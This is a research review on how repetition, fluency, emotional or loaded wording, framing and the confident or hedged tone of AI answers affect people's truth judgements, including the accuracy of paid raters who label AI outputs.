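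Fluency, the ease with which people read and understand a text, is the cue most relevant to wording. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* describes how fluency could affect whether people judge a claim to be true. A claim may be easy to process because it is coherent, the reader has come across it before, or the print is clear. Readers notice the ease more than its cause. The claim feels familiar or right, and they take that feeling as a sign that it is true.

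Trusting familiar statements is often sensible, because they are more likely to be true than unfamiliar ones. For example, people hear that Buenos Aires is the capital of Argentina more often than they hear any one false alternative. But people can also learn the opposite rule. In a 2007 study by Unkelbach, participants were trained on statements that were false when easy to read and true when hard to read. Afterwards, they judged repeated statements to be less true than new ones. This suggests that people interpret ease according to what they have learned, rather than automatically believing what is easy to read.

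### Which fluency effects have replicated

Repetition has by far the strongest evidence. In the original experiment (Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino, 1977), participants rated claims they had seen three times as truer than claims they had seen only once. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. In a 2010 meta-analysis, Dechêne and colleagues estimated the difference in truth ratings between repeated and new statements at about half a standard deviation (*d* = 0.50).

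Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) found a smaller effect in the newest meta-analysis, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, which combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. They saw signs that small studies with weak results were missing from the literature, and after correcting for this they estimated the effect at 0.37 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44).

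Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021) also found the effect in *The Trajectory of Truth*, a Registered Report, meaning that a journal reviewed the study's plan before the data existed. Among 567 people, the effect appeared immediately after the first reading and again after a day, a week and a month. In *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, Hassan and Barber (2021) showed participants the same statements up to 27 times and found that perceived truth rose with the number of repetitions.

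Repetition seems to change people's general tendency to call statements true more than their ability to tell true statements from false ones. Ye and colleagues estimated its effect at 0.46 for true statements and 0.33 for false ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Repetition also affects people who know the facts. In a 2015 study by Fazio, Brashier and colleagues, it made "Deer meat is called veal" more believable to participants who knew the right word was "venison".

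The evidence is weaker for legibility. Reber and Schwarz reported in 1999 that statements seemed truer in high-contrast print than in low-contrast print. In *Truth is in the mind, but beauty is in the eye* (2020), Vogel, Silva and colleagues compared contrast with repetition in the same experiment, repeating each statement only as a paraphrase so that its meaning was familiar but its appearance was not. Repetition affected truth ratings more than contrast did, while contrast had more effect than repetition on how attractive participants found the text. Readers apparently distinguish between kinds of ease, such as familiar meaning and legible print, and rely mainly on the kind that seems relevant to the question.

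Brashier and Marsh cite a single study on rhyme, published by McGlone and Tofighbakhsh in 2000. Participants found "What sobriety conceals, alcohol reveals" more apt than the same saying ending in "unmasks". But aphorisms are not factual claims, and "apt" does not mean quite the same as "true".

Concrete wording is the closest of these cases to a paired rewrite. In 2010 Hansen and Wänke reported that people believed the false statement "The poet C. Dickens wrote the play Miss Sara Sampson" more readily than the equally false "The play Miss Sara Sampson is by the poet C. Dickens". Across 52 such pairs the effect was 0.48 standard deviations, but only 46 people took part. Henderson, Vallée-Tourangeau and Simons repeated the experiment with the original materials in *The Effect of Concrete Wording on Truth Judgements* (2019). The effects were 0.08 among 246 students and 0.11 among 220 people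 online, neither clearly different from zero. FORRT's replication database entry, *Truth From Language and Truth From Fit*, lists this as the only retest and classes it as failed.

The effect of photographs is also doubtful. Several studies found that people were more likely to believe a claim when it appeared with a related photograph, such as a picture of a windmill beside a claim about windmills, even though the picture was no evidence for the claim. Nadarevic and colleagues found no such effect in the three experiments above.

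These results offer only limited support for the idea that fluent wording makes an answer more believable. Repeating a statement or changing its visual contrast leaves the wording the same. Only rhyme and concreteness involve rewriting the sentence, and little of the concreteness effect remained when researchers retested it on larger samples. Fluency could still explain a tone effect, but showing that such an effect exists requires experiments that vary the wording itself, such as those on fluent chatbot answers.

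### Whether the feeling is emotional

People find information mildly pleasant when it is easy to process, according to their own reports and recordings of their smiling muscles. Readers might therefore call a familiar claim true because it makes them feel good. If so, a rater's mood could affect their labels.

In 2011 Unkelbach and colleagues varied whether a claim was good or bad news, for example by stating that the divorce rate in a Spanish city was lower or higher than in the rest of the country. Repetition made both kinds of statement more believable, and whether a statement was positive or negative made no difference to the size of the effect. They called this conclusion preliminary because it rested on failing to find a difference. Positive statements did seem truer overall, although other researchers have found the opposite for negatively framed statistics.

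Koch and Forgas (2012) varied mood instead, by showing participants a happy, sad or neutral film before presenting statements in easy-to-read or hard-to-read print. After the neutral film the easy-to-read statements seemed truer, but after the sad film they did not. Brashier and Marsh suggest that a bad mood may discourage people from trusting their gut feelings. Stump, Rummel and Voss (2021), in *Is it all about the feeling?*, point out that if a good mood encourages people to trust such feelings, the happy film should have strengthened the effect, but the effect appeared to shrink after that film too. The experiment varied legibility, which influences truth ratings less than repetition does.

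Stump and colleagues then tried to change people's feelings briefly. Ninety-seven students judged whether new and repeated statements were true, and just before each judgement a happy, sad or neutral face flashed for 17 milliseconds, too briefly to see clearly. Ten minutes after the first reading, the faces made no difference. A week later, sad faces reduced the effect of repetition, while happy faces still made no difference. In that later session, the study's statistical model estimated that a typical participant accepted 54% of new and 66% of repeated statements after a neutral face, compared with 58% and 63% after a sad one. The sad faces therefore narrowed the gap without making people more sceptical overall. Since this happened in only one of the two sessions, it needs replicating.

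In a second experiment, with 75 students and no faces, Stump and colleagues falsely told one group that hidden pictures might influence their feelings. Repeating statements raised acceptance of them by about 13 percentage points in this group and by 20 points in the other. The researchers suggest that the misinformed students attributed the pleasant feeling of familiarity to the pictures, and so relied on it less. But the false story may instead have made the students distrust all their impressions, pleasant or not.

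Facial recordings are also inconclusive. In *The face of illusory truth*, Stump, Wüstenberg and colleagues (2025) attached electrodes to the faces of 75 students. Ten minutes after the first reading, the frowning muscle was less active for repeated statements than for new ones. Participants were also more likely to answer "true" when they frowned less, and this accounted for part of the effect of repetition. The smiling muscle was no more active for repeated statements. People frown when they concentrate as well as when they are displeased, so the recordings may have measured effort rather than emotion. After a week, repetition still raised the odds of a "true" verdict by 38% but no longer affected the frowning muscle, so the illusory truth effect can occur without this facial reaction.

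Pleasant feelings may contribute to the effect, but ease alone could explain most of these results. In the experiments with films and faces, the emotion also came from outside the statements, so they are better evidence of how a rater's mood affects judgements than of how emotional wording does.

### From trivia experiments to paid rating

*A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect* notes that most studies use trivia statements. Experimenters typically choose statements that few participants can recognise as true or false, and participants judge them one sentence at a time without looking anything up. Raters of AI answers read whole paragraphs, know something about many of the topics and can often use a search engine. Repetition is likely to affect their judgements less on claims they know about. Ye and colleagues found an effect of 0.17 for news headlines, against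 0.41 for trivia and similar statements, and suggest that this may be because researchers did not always choose headlines for their ambiguity.

Repetition makes statements seem truer even to people who are paid for their time. Stump, Hartmann and Klauer (2026), in *The robustness of repetition-based illusory truth and certainty effects in social media*, paid 165 people on the recruitment site Prolific about £9 an hour to judge statements formatted as Instagram posts. A typical participant accepted 54% of the new statements and 89% of the repeated ones, and showing the number of likes did not weaken the effect of repetition.

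Few experiments have paid participants for correct verdicts. Ye and colleagues cite evidence that the effect persists even when participants are paid, but Garcia-Marques and colleagues found a smaller effect among people who were motivated and had mental capacity to spare. A bonus for accuracy might therefore help raters who have time to think, but it cannot give them knowledge they lack.

The order of a rater's tasks may matter more. When participants judged truth at the first reading, the later effect of repetition was 0.10, compared with 0.42 when their first task was unrelated to truth, such as rating how interesting a statement was. A rater who scores style or overall quality before considering truth is closer to the second group. But Brashier and Marsh report that judging truth first helped only people who had the relevant knowledge, and Ye and colleagues note that the benefit seems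 to fade after about two days.

Evidence conflicts on whether warning participants that some statements will be false reduces the effect. Brashier and Marsh cite an unpublished experiment in which the effect was twice as large without the warning. Ye and colleagues found no reliable difference between studies with and without a warning. The experiment is the more direct test, because studies that differ in their warnings also differ in other ways.

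Repetition can also occur within the rating task. InstructGPT's raters ranked several answers to each prompt, and the same misconception could appear in more than one. Different wording would not necessarily prevent the truth effect, since Ye and colleagues found no significant difference between exact repetitions and paraphrases. The prompt may also introduce the claim, as in "Is Kilimanjaro in Kenya?" Mattavelli, Bianchi and Motterlini (2025), in *"Questioning" the truth effect*, found that first seeing information as a question reduces the effect but does not remove it. Raters may reasonably treat agreement among answers as evidence that a claim is true, but the evidence is weak if the answers all come from the same model.

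Fluency could also affect labels by influencing whether a rater looks a claim up. Repetition makes people more confident in their verdicts, and Stump and colleagues suggest that this confidence could keep them from seeking more information. If so, a search engine would help least with false claims that sound right, because raters would see no reason to check them. The experiments described here did not test this, but a labelling project could test it by recording which claims its raters look up.

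## Emotional and loaded wording

To isolate the effect of tone on belief, researchers have to word the same claim both emotionally and neutrally. Much of the evidence that emotional language makes false claims more believable compares different claims instead. A furious post about a government plot and a dry one about a tax form, for example, differ in content as well as tone, so comparing them can't show which of the two affects belief. Many researchers and technology companies nonetheless assume that emotional language has this effect because it distracts readers from the facts. Google, for instance, has shown millions of people videos that warn against emotional manipulation.

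### The same headline in two versions

*Emotional language reduces belief in false claims* (Phillips, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments. For the first two, the researchers took false stories from Snopes and other fact-checking organisations and wrote two headlines for each, one with strongly negative emotional language and one with little. In the first, 1,005 people read three headlines, either all emotional or all plain. In the second, 1,002 people read two of each kind. Participants rated how true each headline was and how far they agreed with it, both on five-point scales, and the researchers averaged the two ratings.

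Among people who saw no fact-check, the emotional versions scored about a third of a point lower in both experiments. This surprised the researchers, who had designed the experiments mainly to test whether emotional claims are harder to correct. Fact-checks reduced belief in the emotional versions less, mostly because readers already doubted them.

The third experiment was a reanalysis of data from an earlier study in which 509 people rated the accuracy of 32 headlines, half of them true, on a six-point scale. Emotional wording lowered the ratings of false headlines by 0.35 points and those of true headlines by 0.14. It therefore made people more sceptical of both kinds of headline, but also better at telling them apart.

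Emotional wording can make a set of labels more or less accurate, depending on how many of the claims are true. It moved ratings 0.35 points in the right direction for each false claim and 0.14 points in the wrong direction for each true one. These effects cancel out when about 71% of the claims are true. Above that share, emotional wording makes the labels less accurate overall. This may be the case for chatbot answers, since most of their claims are probably true.

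The effect varied widely from claim to claim. Phillips and colleagues estimated it separately for 45 claims, with an average drop of 0.22 points. About 89% of the variation between estimates reflected real differences between claims rather than chance (I² = 88.67%). The estimated standard deviation of the true effects was 0.27, larger than the average effect. If the effects follow a normal distribution, emotional wording would make about one claim in five more believable. A developer therefore can't correct for emotional wording by adding a fixed amount to every score.

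### Why readers doubted the emotional versions

Emotional wording might lower belief because it upsets readers, or because they take it as a sign of an unreliable source. The second experiment offers a clue. Before it began, a separate group had rated how much emotion each version stirred. Phillips and colleagues then chose five pairs in which the emotional version stirred clearly more negative feeling than the plain one, and five in which the difference was not significant. If feelings caused the doubt, the drop in belief should have been larger for the first five pairs. It was 66.6% smaller. (One sentence in the paper's discussion states the reverse, but the reported results show a smaller drop.)

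This suggests that readers took the style as a sign of unreliability. Phillips and colleagues add that emotional language may make a writer seem less educated. But comparing five pairs with five others is weak evidence when the claims differ so much. The preliminary ratings are also ambiguous, because the question was about how much emotion a headline made people feel, while the instructions were to rate how much emotion it communicated.

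Some of the doubt may also have been justified. For example, rewriting "The city's water contains lead" as "The city is poisoning our children with lead" adds an accusation. Phillips and colleagues tried to keep the central claim the same, but acknowledge that adding emotional language changed the headlines in some way. Where it added a doubtful claim, tone does not fully explain a lower rating.

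Phillips and colleagues also looked for the pattern outside the laboratory, in Community Notes, where users of the social network X write corrections to posts and rate one another's corrections as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. They used software to measure the emotional language in 58,358 notes. As negative language rose from about 7% to 60% of a note, the predicted chance of a "helpful" rating fell from 63% to 49%. The chance fell less, from 58% to 54%, as positive language rose from about 1.5% to 16%.

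These figures are only correlations. Emotional notes may also have had weaker evidence or worse arguments, and a note can be accurate without being helpful. In an earlier analysis, Pröllochs found that positive notes were rated as more helpful, but he combined positive and negative language into a single score.

By contrast, among the posts that these notes corrected, the more emotional ones received more likes and reposts. This may be one reason people assume that emotional language persuades. Likes and reposts are poor evidence of how emotional wording affects truth labels, because raters are explicitly asked about accuracy, while people often share posts they would not believe if they stopped to consider whether they were accurate.

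### Emotional readers and emotional wording

Other research seems to contradict these findings. In *Reliance on emotion promotes belief in fake news* (Martel, Pennycook and Rand, 2020), people who relied on their emotions believed more false news. The researchers ran four experiments with 3,884 participants in total. They told some to judge headlines by emotion and others by reason, and three of the experiments included a control group that received neither instruction. False headlines averaged 1.32 points above the bottom of a six-point scale in the emotion group and 1.20 in the control group. Ratings of true headlines did not differ significantly.

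Everyone in these experiments read the same kind of headlines and only the instructions differed, so the results concern how people read, not how a claim is worded. The instruction to use emotion was so blunt that participants may have guessed what the researchers expected. The fourth experiment, which recruited people through a different platform, found no effect, possibly because fewer of them followed the instructions. Telling people to rely on reason was no better than telling them nothing, so asking raters to be rational in a labelling guide may achieve little.

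In *Emotion may predict susceptibility to fake news*, Bago, Rosenzweig and colleagues asked 998 people whether each of 16 headlines described a real event, and had them choose emojis for what they felt on reading it. When people felt an emotion, the odds that they believed the headline were about 3.3 times higher for true headlines and 4.2 times higher for false ones. They were therefore worse overall at telling true headlines from false ones, although anger was associated with better discernment for headlines that conflicted with the reader's politics.

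It is unclear whether emotion causes belief or belief causes emotion, since people may feel afraid because they believe a threat is real. Bago and colleagues tested this by asking people to suppress their feelings or to interpret the headlines unemotionally. The first of three experiments suggested that suppression helped, but the other two did not replicate this.

A reader's emotions and a headline's emotional wording can thus have opposite effects on belief. In the first two experiments by Phillips and colleagues, participants who reported more negative feelings believed the false headlines more, while emotional wording made the headlines less believable. The size of the wording effect did not depend on participants' feelings. The same distinction between a reader's emotions and emotional wording applies to the earlier experiments with sad films and faces.

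### Doubt that fades after the first reading

Phillips and colleagues asked people to judge claims almost immediately after reading them. In *The Immediate and Delayed Beliefs in Headlines With High-arousal Sentence Starters* (2025, *Communication Research*), Xiaoyu Zhou and colleagues also examined later judgements, using health headlines with added openings such as "Shocking!" or "Warning!". Petrova (2025) describes the five experiments in *Shocking headlines spark initial doubt but eventually build belief*. In the first, 503 people rated headlines such as "Smoking may bring lower back pain", with or without "Shocking!" in front. Participants initially rated the sensational versions as less true. When they rated the headlines again 54 days later, without the added words, they believed the claims that had first appeared with "Shocking!" more than they had before.

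Removing "Shocking!" could by itself have raised the ratings, since the word gave people the reason for doubt. A later experiment addressed this by reminding some participants of the original headline, including its sensational words, and their belief still rose. The researchers explain the pattern as a sleeper effect, in which people remember a message but stop connecting it with the cue that made them distrust it. Alternatively, sensational wording may make the claim easier to remember. A rise from a low starting point does not mean that people ended up believing sensational headlines more than plain ones.

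Other experiments in the series found a similar rise after two weeks, even when participants had read a full article. The initial drop and the later rise were both medium-sized. The researchers used only true claims to avoid implanting false beliefs, so the experiments could not measure how well participants distinguished true claims from false ones. The participants were Chinese, and readers elsewhere may react differently to sensational language.

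Most raters judge an answer soon after reading it, so their labels should reflect the initial doubt. The later rise could matter if they see the same claim in another task after several weeks. A project that reuses claims should therefore record which ones each rater has seen.

### Positive and negative versions of one statistic

Wording can carry a connotation without sounding emotional. If vaccination programmes reach 70% of a country's population, an answer can say that they reach 70% or that they do not reach 30%. The facts are the same, but the second version draws attention to the bad outcome. In three experiments, Hilbig (*Sad, thus true*, 2009) found that people were more likely to believe the negative version of a statistic. The effects ranged from 0.60 to 0.82 standard deviations, which is larger than the usual effect of repetition.

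One explanation is that people learn to associate bad news with reliable sources. *Trusting the Facts* (Lindgren, Lindholm and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment by Koch and Peter in which people guessed where statistics came from. Participants tended to attribute negative versions to news reports and positive ones to political speeches. Lindgren and colleagues' own survey experiment in Sweden also found that people judged negative versions truer overall, but the effect depended on what they already thought about the issue.

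In *Less Than I Expected and oh so True?*, Jaffé and Greifeneder failed to reproduce the effect with eight new statistics about the health and well-being of women in German-speaking countries. Their 182 participants judged the positive versions true slightly more often than the negative ones. The researchers then noticed that the negative versions people tended to believe were less bad than expected. They asked another group to guess the percentages and used these guesses to choose new figures for two further experiments.

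| Percentages in the statements | Negative version judged true | Positive version judged true |
|---|---|---|
| Real figures (182 people) | 50% | 56% |
| Bad outcome made rarer than expected (114 people) | 55% | 43% |
| Both versions' figures set below expectations* | 57% | 54% |
| Both versions' figures set above expectations* | 45% | 55% |

*These rows come from one experiment with 234 people, in which the positive and negative versions no longer stated equivalent facts.

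People were more willing to believe a statistic about how common a bad outcome was if the figure was lower than they had expected. For example, participants expected about 54% of women to be dissatisfied with their looks, so a figure of 31% was good news. Jaffé and Greifeneder suggest that people want to believe such news, but they did not test this explanation directly.

Grammar may matter too. *Negative or Negated, Thus True?* reports five later studies in which negation had a more consistent effect than whether the topic was good or bad. "Not satisfied" is a negation, while "dissatisfied" names something bad. People who are not satisfied may be either unhappy or indifferent, so a negated statement can cover more cases, which could make it safer to judge true. Because of this difference in meaning, swapping one phrase for the other would not produce a strict paired rewrite.

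Some summaries overstate how settled the evidence is. For example, Bertram and colleagues, including Greifeneder, still wrote in 2025 that people "consistently" judge negative versions as truer. For someone collecting truth labels, it is safer to conclude that framing can matter when raters do not look up the figure, and that the direction of the effect depends on the topic and on what raters expect. Hilbig's later analysis attributed the effect to response bias, not to differences in what people knew.

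### Neutral words that usually appear in bad company

Even a word that seems neutral can affect readers if it usually appears near good or bad ones. "Cause", for example, often comes before "problems", "death" or "damage". Linguists call this semantic prosody. People rate "cause" on its own as neutral, at 5.13 on a scale from 1 (very unpleasant) to 9 (very pleasant).

Hauser and Schwarz (2023) review their experiments on such words. In one, 405 people read that a substance either "causes" or "produces" "endocrination of abdominal lipid tissue", an invented medical outcome. Of those who read "causes", 72.9% thought the outcome was bad, compared with 48.5% of those who read "produces". In another, people preferred a bank's slogan when it used "lend", which tends to appear with positive words, instead of "loan", but by only 0.22 points on a five-point scale.

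In a third experiment, the difference was much larger. Participants read about a politician whose legislation had "caused" or "produced" additional work for middle-class families. They estimated that these families would rate the legislation at 3.0 on a seven-point scale if it had "caused" the work and 5.3 if it had "produced" it. But "additional work" can mean extra chores or extra jobs, and the verb may have influenced which meaning readers chose, and therefore what they thought the sentence claimed.

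Participants in these experiments judged whether something was good, likeable or likely, not whether a statement was true. Wording could also affect truth labels, but this is untested. Suppose an answer says that a drug "caused weight loss in most patients". A rater who knows that the drug is meant to treat obesity might think the answer wrongly describes the weight loss as a side effect, and mark it false. The word "caused" would then have affected the label by suggesting a false claim, much as "admitted" did in the example about the mayor.

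Such words are hard to screen out, because reviewers looking for loaded language would probably not flag "cause". Some software for measuring emotional tone can miss them too, because it relies on people's ratings of individual words. Hauser and Schwarz compared the ratings of 13,772 words with those of the words they usually appear beside, and found 307 for which the two differed enough to suggest semantic prosody. They tested only a few of these, and the associations may vary between readers. People who learned English as a second language have seen words used in different combinations, and so have scientists, who often use "cause" without implying harm. Raters from many countries may therefore react differently to the same word.

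### AI-written arguments judged by paid annotators

None of the experiments on headlines, statistics or semantic prosody asked people to judge AI answers. Many participants were paid, but they were members of the public taking part in research rather than raters. The closest study to AI labelling is *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* (Chen, Greschner and colleagues, 2025), in which paid annotators judged arguments that language models had made more emotional, but they looked for faulty reasoning rather than false facts.

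Chen and colleagues started with 200 short arguments, each containing one of five common fallacies, such as attacking a person instead of their argument. Four language models wrote 800 emotional versions by adding a personal story, a vivid mental picture or loaded words, as in "Being sadly overweight leads to a heartbreakingly shortened lifespan". For each argument, three annotators recruited through Prolific named the fallacy, if they saw one, and rated how convincing the argument was. The annotators were native English speakers with at least a college education, and had taken a short quiz on fallacies.

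| Version | Fallacy detection (F1) | Convincingness |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.563 | −0.031 |
| Mental picture added | 0.505 | 0.012 |
| Loaded words | 0.473 | −0.072 |
| Personal story added | 0.468 | 0.096 |

F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that falls when annotators miss a fallacy or name the wrong one. Convincingness is measured in standard deviations from each annotator's average. Emotional rewriting lowered F1 by 14.5% on average, while convincingness barely changed. Loaded words lowered F1 the most for three of the four models, although personal stories had a slightly lower average score. Extra length does not seem to explain the drop, because annotators did better when the rewrite added more text. Chen and colleagues suggest that loaded words make a fallacy harder to spot by spreading it through the text, while an added story leaves the original argument intact.

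The share of arguments that annotators marked as fallacious fell from about 91% to 86%. Because every argument contained a fallacy, the study could not show whether annotators became worse at telling good arguments from bad ones or less ready to call anything fallacious. The rewrites were also not always faithful. In a preliminary check of a wider range of models and methods, the original reasoning survived in 89% of cases. One rewrite replaced "don't like" with "hate" in a claim about people's attitudes to K-pop, which changes the claim as well as its tone.

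Annotators reported feeling an emotion for only about half the arguments. Those who felt fear were significantly worse at identifying fallacies than those who felt nothing, and those who felt enjoyment scored best. As in Bago and colleagues' study, these are correlations and do not show that the feelings caused the mistakes.

These results are compatible with those of Phillips and colleagues, because doubting a claim is a different task from finding what is wrong with it. Readers can distrust an emotional headline without identifying an error, but Chen and colleagues' annotators had to name the fault. Loaded words made the fault harder to name, even though the arguments containing them seemed, if anything, slightly less convincing than the originals. Similarly, a rater might give a loaded answer a low overall score and still miss its false statement.

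## Confident, hedged, fluent and friendly AI answers

The annotators in Chen and colleagues' study had to find faulty reasoning in emotional arguments. Other researchers have varied how confident, fluent or friendly an AI answer sounds and tested whether people notice false facts. In some of these experiments, participants act as raters and mark errors or choose the better of two answers. In others, they act as users who read a chatbot's answer and say what they believe or how credible they find it. Only raters produce labels, but the experiments with users usually change fewer things at once, which makes the cause of an effect easier to identify.

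### Factual errors in cautious and assertive answers

In the experiment most like paid truth labelling, Hosking and colleagues found that raters miss more factual errors in confident answers. In their earlier study of overall scores, crowdworkers (people recruited online for short paid tasks) checked news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides for ten faults: harmful content, poor grammar or spelling, posing as a person, repetition, refusal, wrong format, irrelevance, factual errors, misrepresenting the request, and self-contradiction.

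To estimate how much each fault lowered the overall score, the researchers used a Lasso regression, which sets the weights of weak influences to zero. Six of the ten faults kept some weight. The other four were the rarest, so their zero weights do not show that raters tolerate them. The low weight of factual errors is hard to interpret, because the regression could include only the errors that crowdworkers had marked. If the crowdworkers missed many, the estimate is a poor measure of how raters respond to errors they notice.

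For the experiment on tone, Hosking and colleagues gave five language models similar tasks, with instructions that the crowdworkers never saw. In one version, they told the model to respond "in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way", as if unfamiliar with the topic. In another, they asked for an authoritative and persuasive response, as if the model were very knowledgeable. In a third they asked for simple language, as if for a child, and in a fourth for long words and technical terms. Together with a baseline version, this produced 1,500 answers, 300 of each kind.

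The hidden instructions might have changed how many errors the models actually made, so the researchers checked 300 answers for each type of fault and treated their own labels as the expert standard. The table gives the share of answers with a factual error, excluding refusals.

| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers' labels | Researchers' labels |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
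| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowdworkers marked errors about three times as often in cautious answers as in assertive ones, while the researchers found errors about half as often in the cautious answers. A developer who relied on the crowdworkers would have judged the assertive version more accurate, when it was probably less accurate. Complex language did not significantly change the crowdworkers' labels.

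Crowdworkers were instructed to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but few can have had time to do this thoroughly. They earned £0.60 for each pair of answers and a median of more than £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes. In that time they had to read a request and two answers, and check each answer for seven kinds of fault. Hosking and colleagues also kept only the most common of the four verdicts on each answer, so an error that only one person noticed was not counted. This would lower the crowdworkers' figures for all five versions, but does not by itself explain why the figures fell as the answers became more assertive.

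Crowdworkers also overlooked repetition in assertive answers. They marked it in 1.2% of these answers, while the researchers marked it in 10.5%. For cautious answers, the figures were 2.3% and 4.2%. Raters can notice repetition without looking anything up, so the assertive tone may have improved their impression of the whole answer as well as their belief in its facts. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form an overall impression at first sight, which then influences how they judge each fault. This would also explain why crowdworkers in the earlier experiment found more factual errors in answers to the wrong prompt.

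### How much of the difference is due to tone

The cautious and assertive answers differed in their claims as well as their wording, because each hidden instruction produced a new answer rather than a rewrite of the same one. When asked how to make sloe gin, for example, one model given the cautious instruction wrote that it didn't know much about this and explained how to make ordinary gin instead. Cautious answers also tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be false. Errors in the assertive answers may have been harder to spot.

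The cautious instruction also raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%. Excluding refusals makes the remaining answers easier to compare, but those answers may be to easier requests. Hosking and colleagues repeated the analysis with refusals included and reached much the same conclusions.

The expert labels are based on only 300 answers, 60 for each of the five versions. The percentages match 6 errors in 48 cautious answers and 14 in 57 assertive ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers also knew what they expected to find and may have looked harder for errors in answers that sounded overconfident. But the crowdworkers' figures do not depend on these labels. The drop from 7.1% to 2.2% would be right only if the assertive answers were more accurate, and the researchers' check suggests they were less accurate.

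Other crowdworkers rated how "assertive and persuasive" each answer was. People had marked fewer errors in the answers that were rated higher, whether or not the model had received a hidden instruction. This is weaker evidence than the main comparison, because people may call an answer persuasive when they already believe it.

All the models in the experiment date from 2023 or earlier. Current models make fewer obvious mistakes, so raters now have to find subtler ones. Tone may matter more when an error is hard to see, but the experiment cannot show whether it does. It provides good evidence that crowdworkers' truth labels were less reliable for assertive answers, and weaker evidence that tone alone was the cause.

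Assertive answers also received better overall scores. The correlation between assertiveness and quality was 0.68, compared with 0.53 for complexity. However, raters may also call an answer assertive because they think it is good. Overall scores matched the marked errors more closely when the person scoring the answer had just checked it for errors. As in the experiments on repeated statements, what raters do first seems to affect what they notice.

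### Planted errors and bad grammar

Researchers who plant errors in answers know which answers are false. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 write twelve versions of the answer to each of 40 general questions, then corrected the results by hand. Some answers were accurate and well written, some contained factual errors, and others were accurate but had an English learner's spelling or grammar mistakes. Each type came in versions of about 100 and 50 words. The factual errors ranged from an invented name to advice such as drinking ten cups of coffee a day to relieve stress.

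In all, 377 crowdworkers in the United States chose the better answer or declared a tie in 5,280 comparisons. Twenty people whom Wu and Aji call experts judged 200 of the same comparisons. They had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country but were not professional fact-checkers.

Wu and Aji converted the choices into Elo ratings, a system from chess that resembles the Bradley–Terry model. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. The ratings they published imply the following shares of wins, with a tie counting as half a win:

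| Answer A | Answer B | Crowdworkers: A wins | Experts: A wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Several major factual errors | 59% | 83% |
| Correct | Correct, with bad grammar | 61% | 58% |
| Correct, with bad grammar | Several major factual errors | 49% | 78% |
| Correct, half as long | Several major factual errors | 42% | 69% |

Crowdworkers penalized bad grammar about as much as several major factual errors. They also tended to prefer a long false answer to a short true one. The experts put accuracy ahead of grammar and length when the errors were major, but they slightly preferred a fluent answer with one minor error to an accurate answer with bad grammar. The experts' ratings are less precise, since each version appeared in only about 33 of their comparisons.

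These are preference labels, so they do not show that crowdworkers believed the false answers. Some may have noticed an error and still found the longer answer more useful, particularly because level of detail was one of the criteria. When Wu and Aji asked people to judge accuracy, helpfulness and language separately, the crowdworkers' evaluations did not significantly improve, which suggests that they had often missed the errors rather than excused them.

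Raters may rely more on wording as the work becomes harder. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had people evaluate answers from several language models in three rounds of increasingly demanding tasks. As the tasks became denser, evaluators relied more on surface cues and accepted well-written but false answers as credible. They also confused criteria such as correctness, relevance and consistency, much as Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers did. But the rating form also changed each round, for example from detailed scales to checklists, so the form, fatigue or task difficulty could explain the change. A labelling project could separate these explanations by giving raters short and long answers in random order on the same form.

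### Stated confidence and hedging

Users do not have to look for errors, so they may react differently from raters. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) studied confidence and detail in an experiment with 304 adults in the United States. Participants rated a factual claim on a slider from 0 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true), read an AI answer, and then rated the claim again. Each person judged 12 factual claims this way, and 12 opinions for which the slider measured agreement.

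A language model wrote each answer in three tones. Hedged answers contained phrases such as "I'm not sure", confident ones contained emphatic words such as "undoubtedly", and plain ones contained neither. In each tone, the model wrote a brief version with one fact and one source, and a detailed version with at least two facts, two sources and two statistics. The table combines the results for facts and opinions.

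| Tone of the answer | Average move towards the AI's position | Participants moved away from it |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 10.6 points | 22.7% of the time |
| Plain | 15.6 points | 17.6% of the time |
| Confident | 13.2 points | 17.5% of the time |

(For confident answers, the paper's text gives 45.1% in the last column, but the counts it reports work out at 17.5%.)

Hedged answers changed people's minds least, and boosters such as "undoubtedly" did not make an answer more convincing than plain wording did. The odds that a participant would switch sides were about 2.1 times as high after a plain answer as after a hedged one, while confident answers did not differ significantly from hedged ones on this measure. Perhaps readers already treat a plain statement as certain, so boosters add little and can sound overdone. The apparent advantage of plain wording over boosters is less certain, because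 Wu and colleagues compared plain and confident answers only with hedged ones, not with each other.

Changing a judgement less after a hedged answer is not necessarily a bias, because a hedge can convey real doubt about the evidence. But some of the hedges were misplaced. One answer about where the 2016 Olympics took place read "I believe it might be Rio de Janeiro, Brazil" and cited the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. A rater who checked that source would have no reason to rate the claim differently from an unhedged version.

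The AI's answers to factual questions were always correct, though participants did not know this. Their accuracy rose from 63% before the answers to 80% afterwards. Hedges made people more cautious about accepting the answers, which presumably kept some from correcting a mistake. That caution would have been useful if some answers had been false. Because none were, the experiment could not show whether tone affected people's ability to tell true answers from false ones or only their general readiness to accept what the AI told them.

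Separately, detailed answers moved participants about 3.7 points further towards the AI's position than brief ones did. The detailed answers gave more evidence, so this was not an effect of tone. A rewrite meant to change only an answer's confidence must therefore not add or remove facts, sources or figures.

*Communicating scientific findings with the public* (Hunsberger, Geraci and Vaid, 2026) also found an advantage for assertive wording. In two experiments, people with misconceptions about health read scientific explanations that contained either tentative phrases, such as "evidence suggests", or assertive ones, such as "this is proven". Both kinds corrected misconceptions, but the assertive explanations did so more effectively, and people found them more convincing. The explanations were not presented as AI answers. The phrases also differ in meaning, since a finding can have evidence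 in its favour without being proven.

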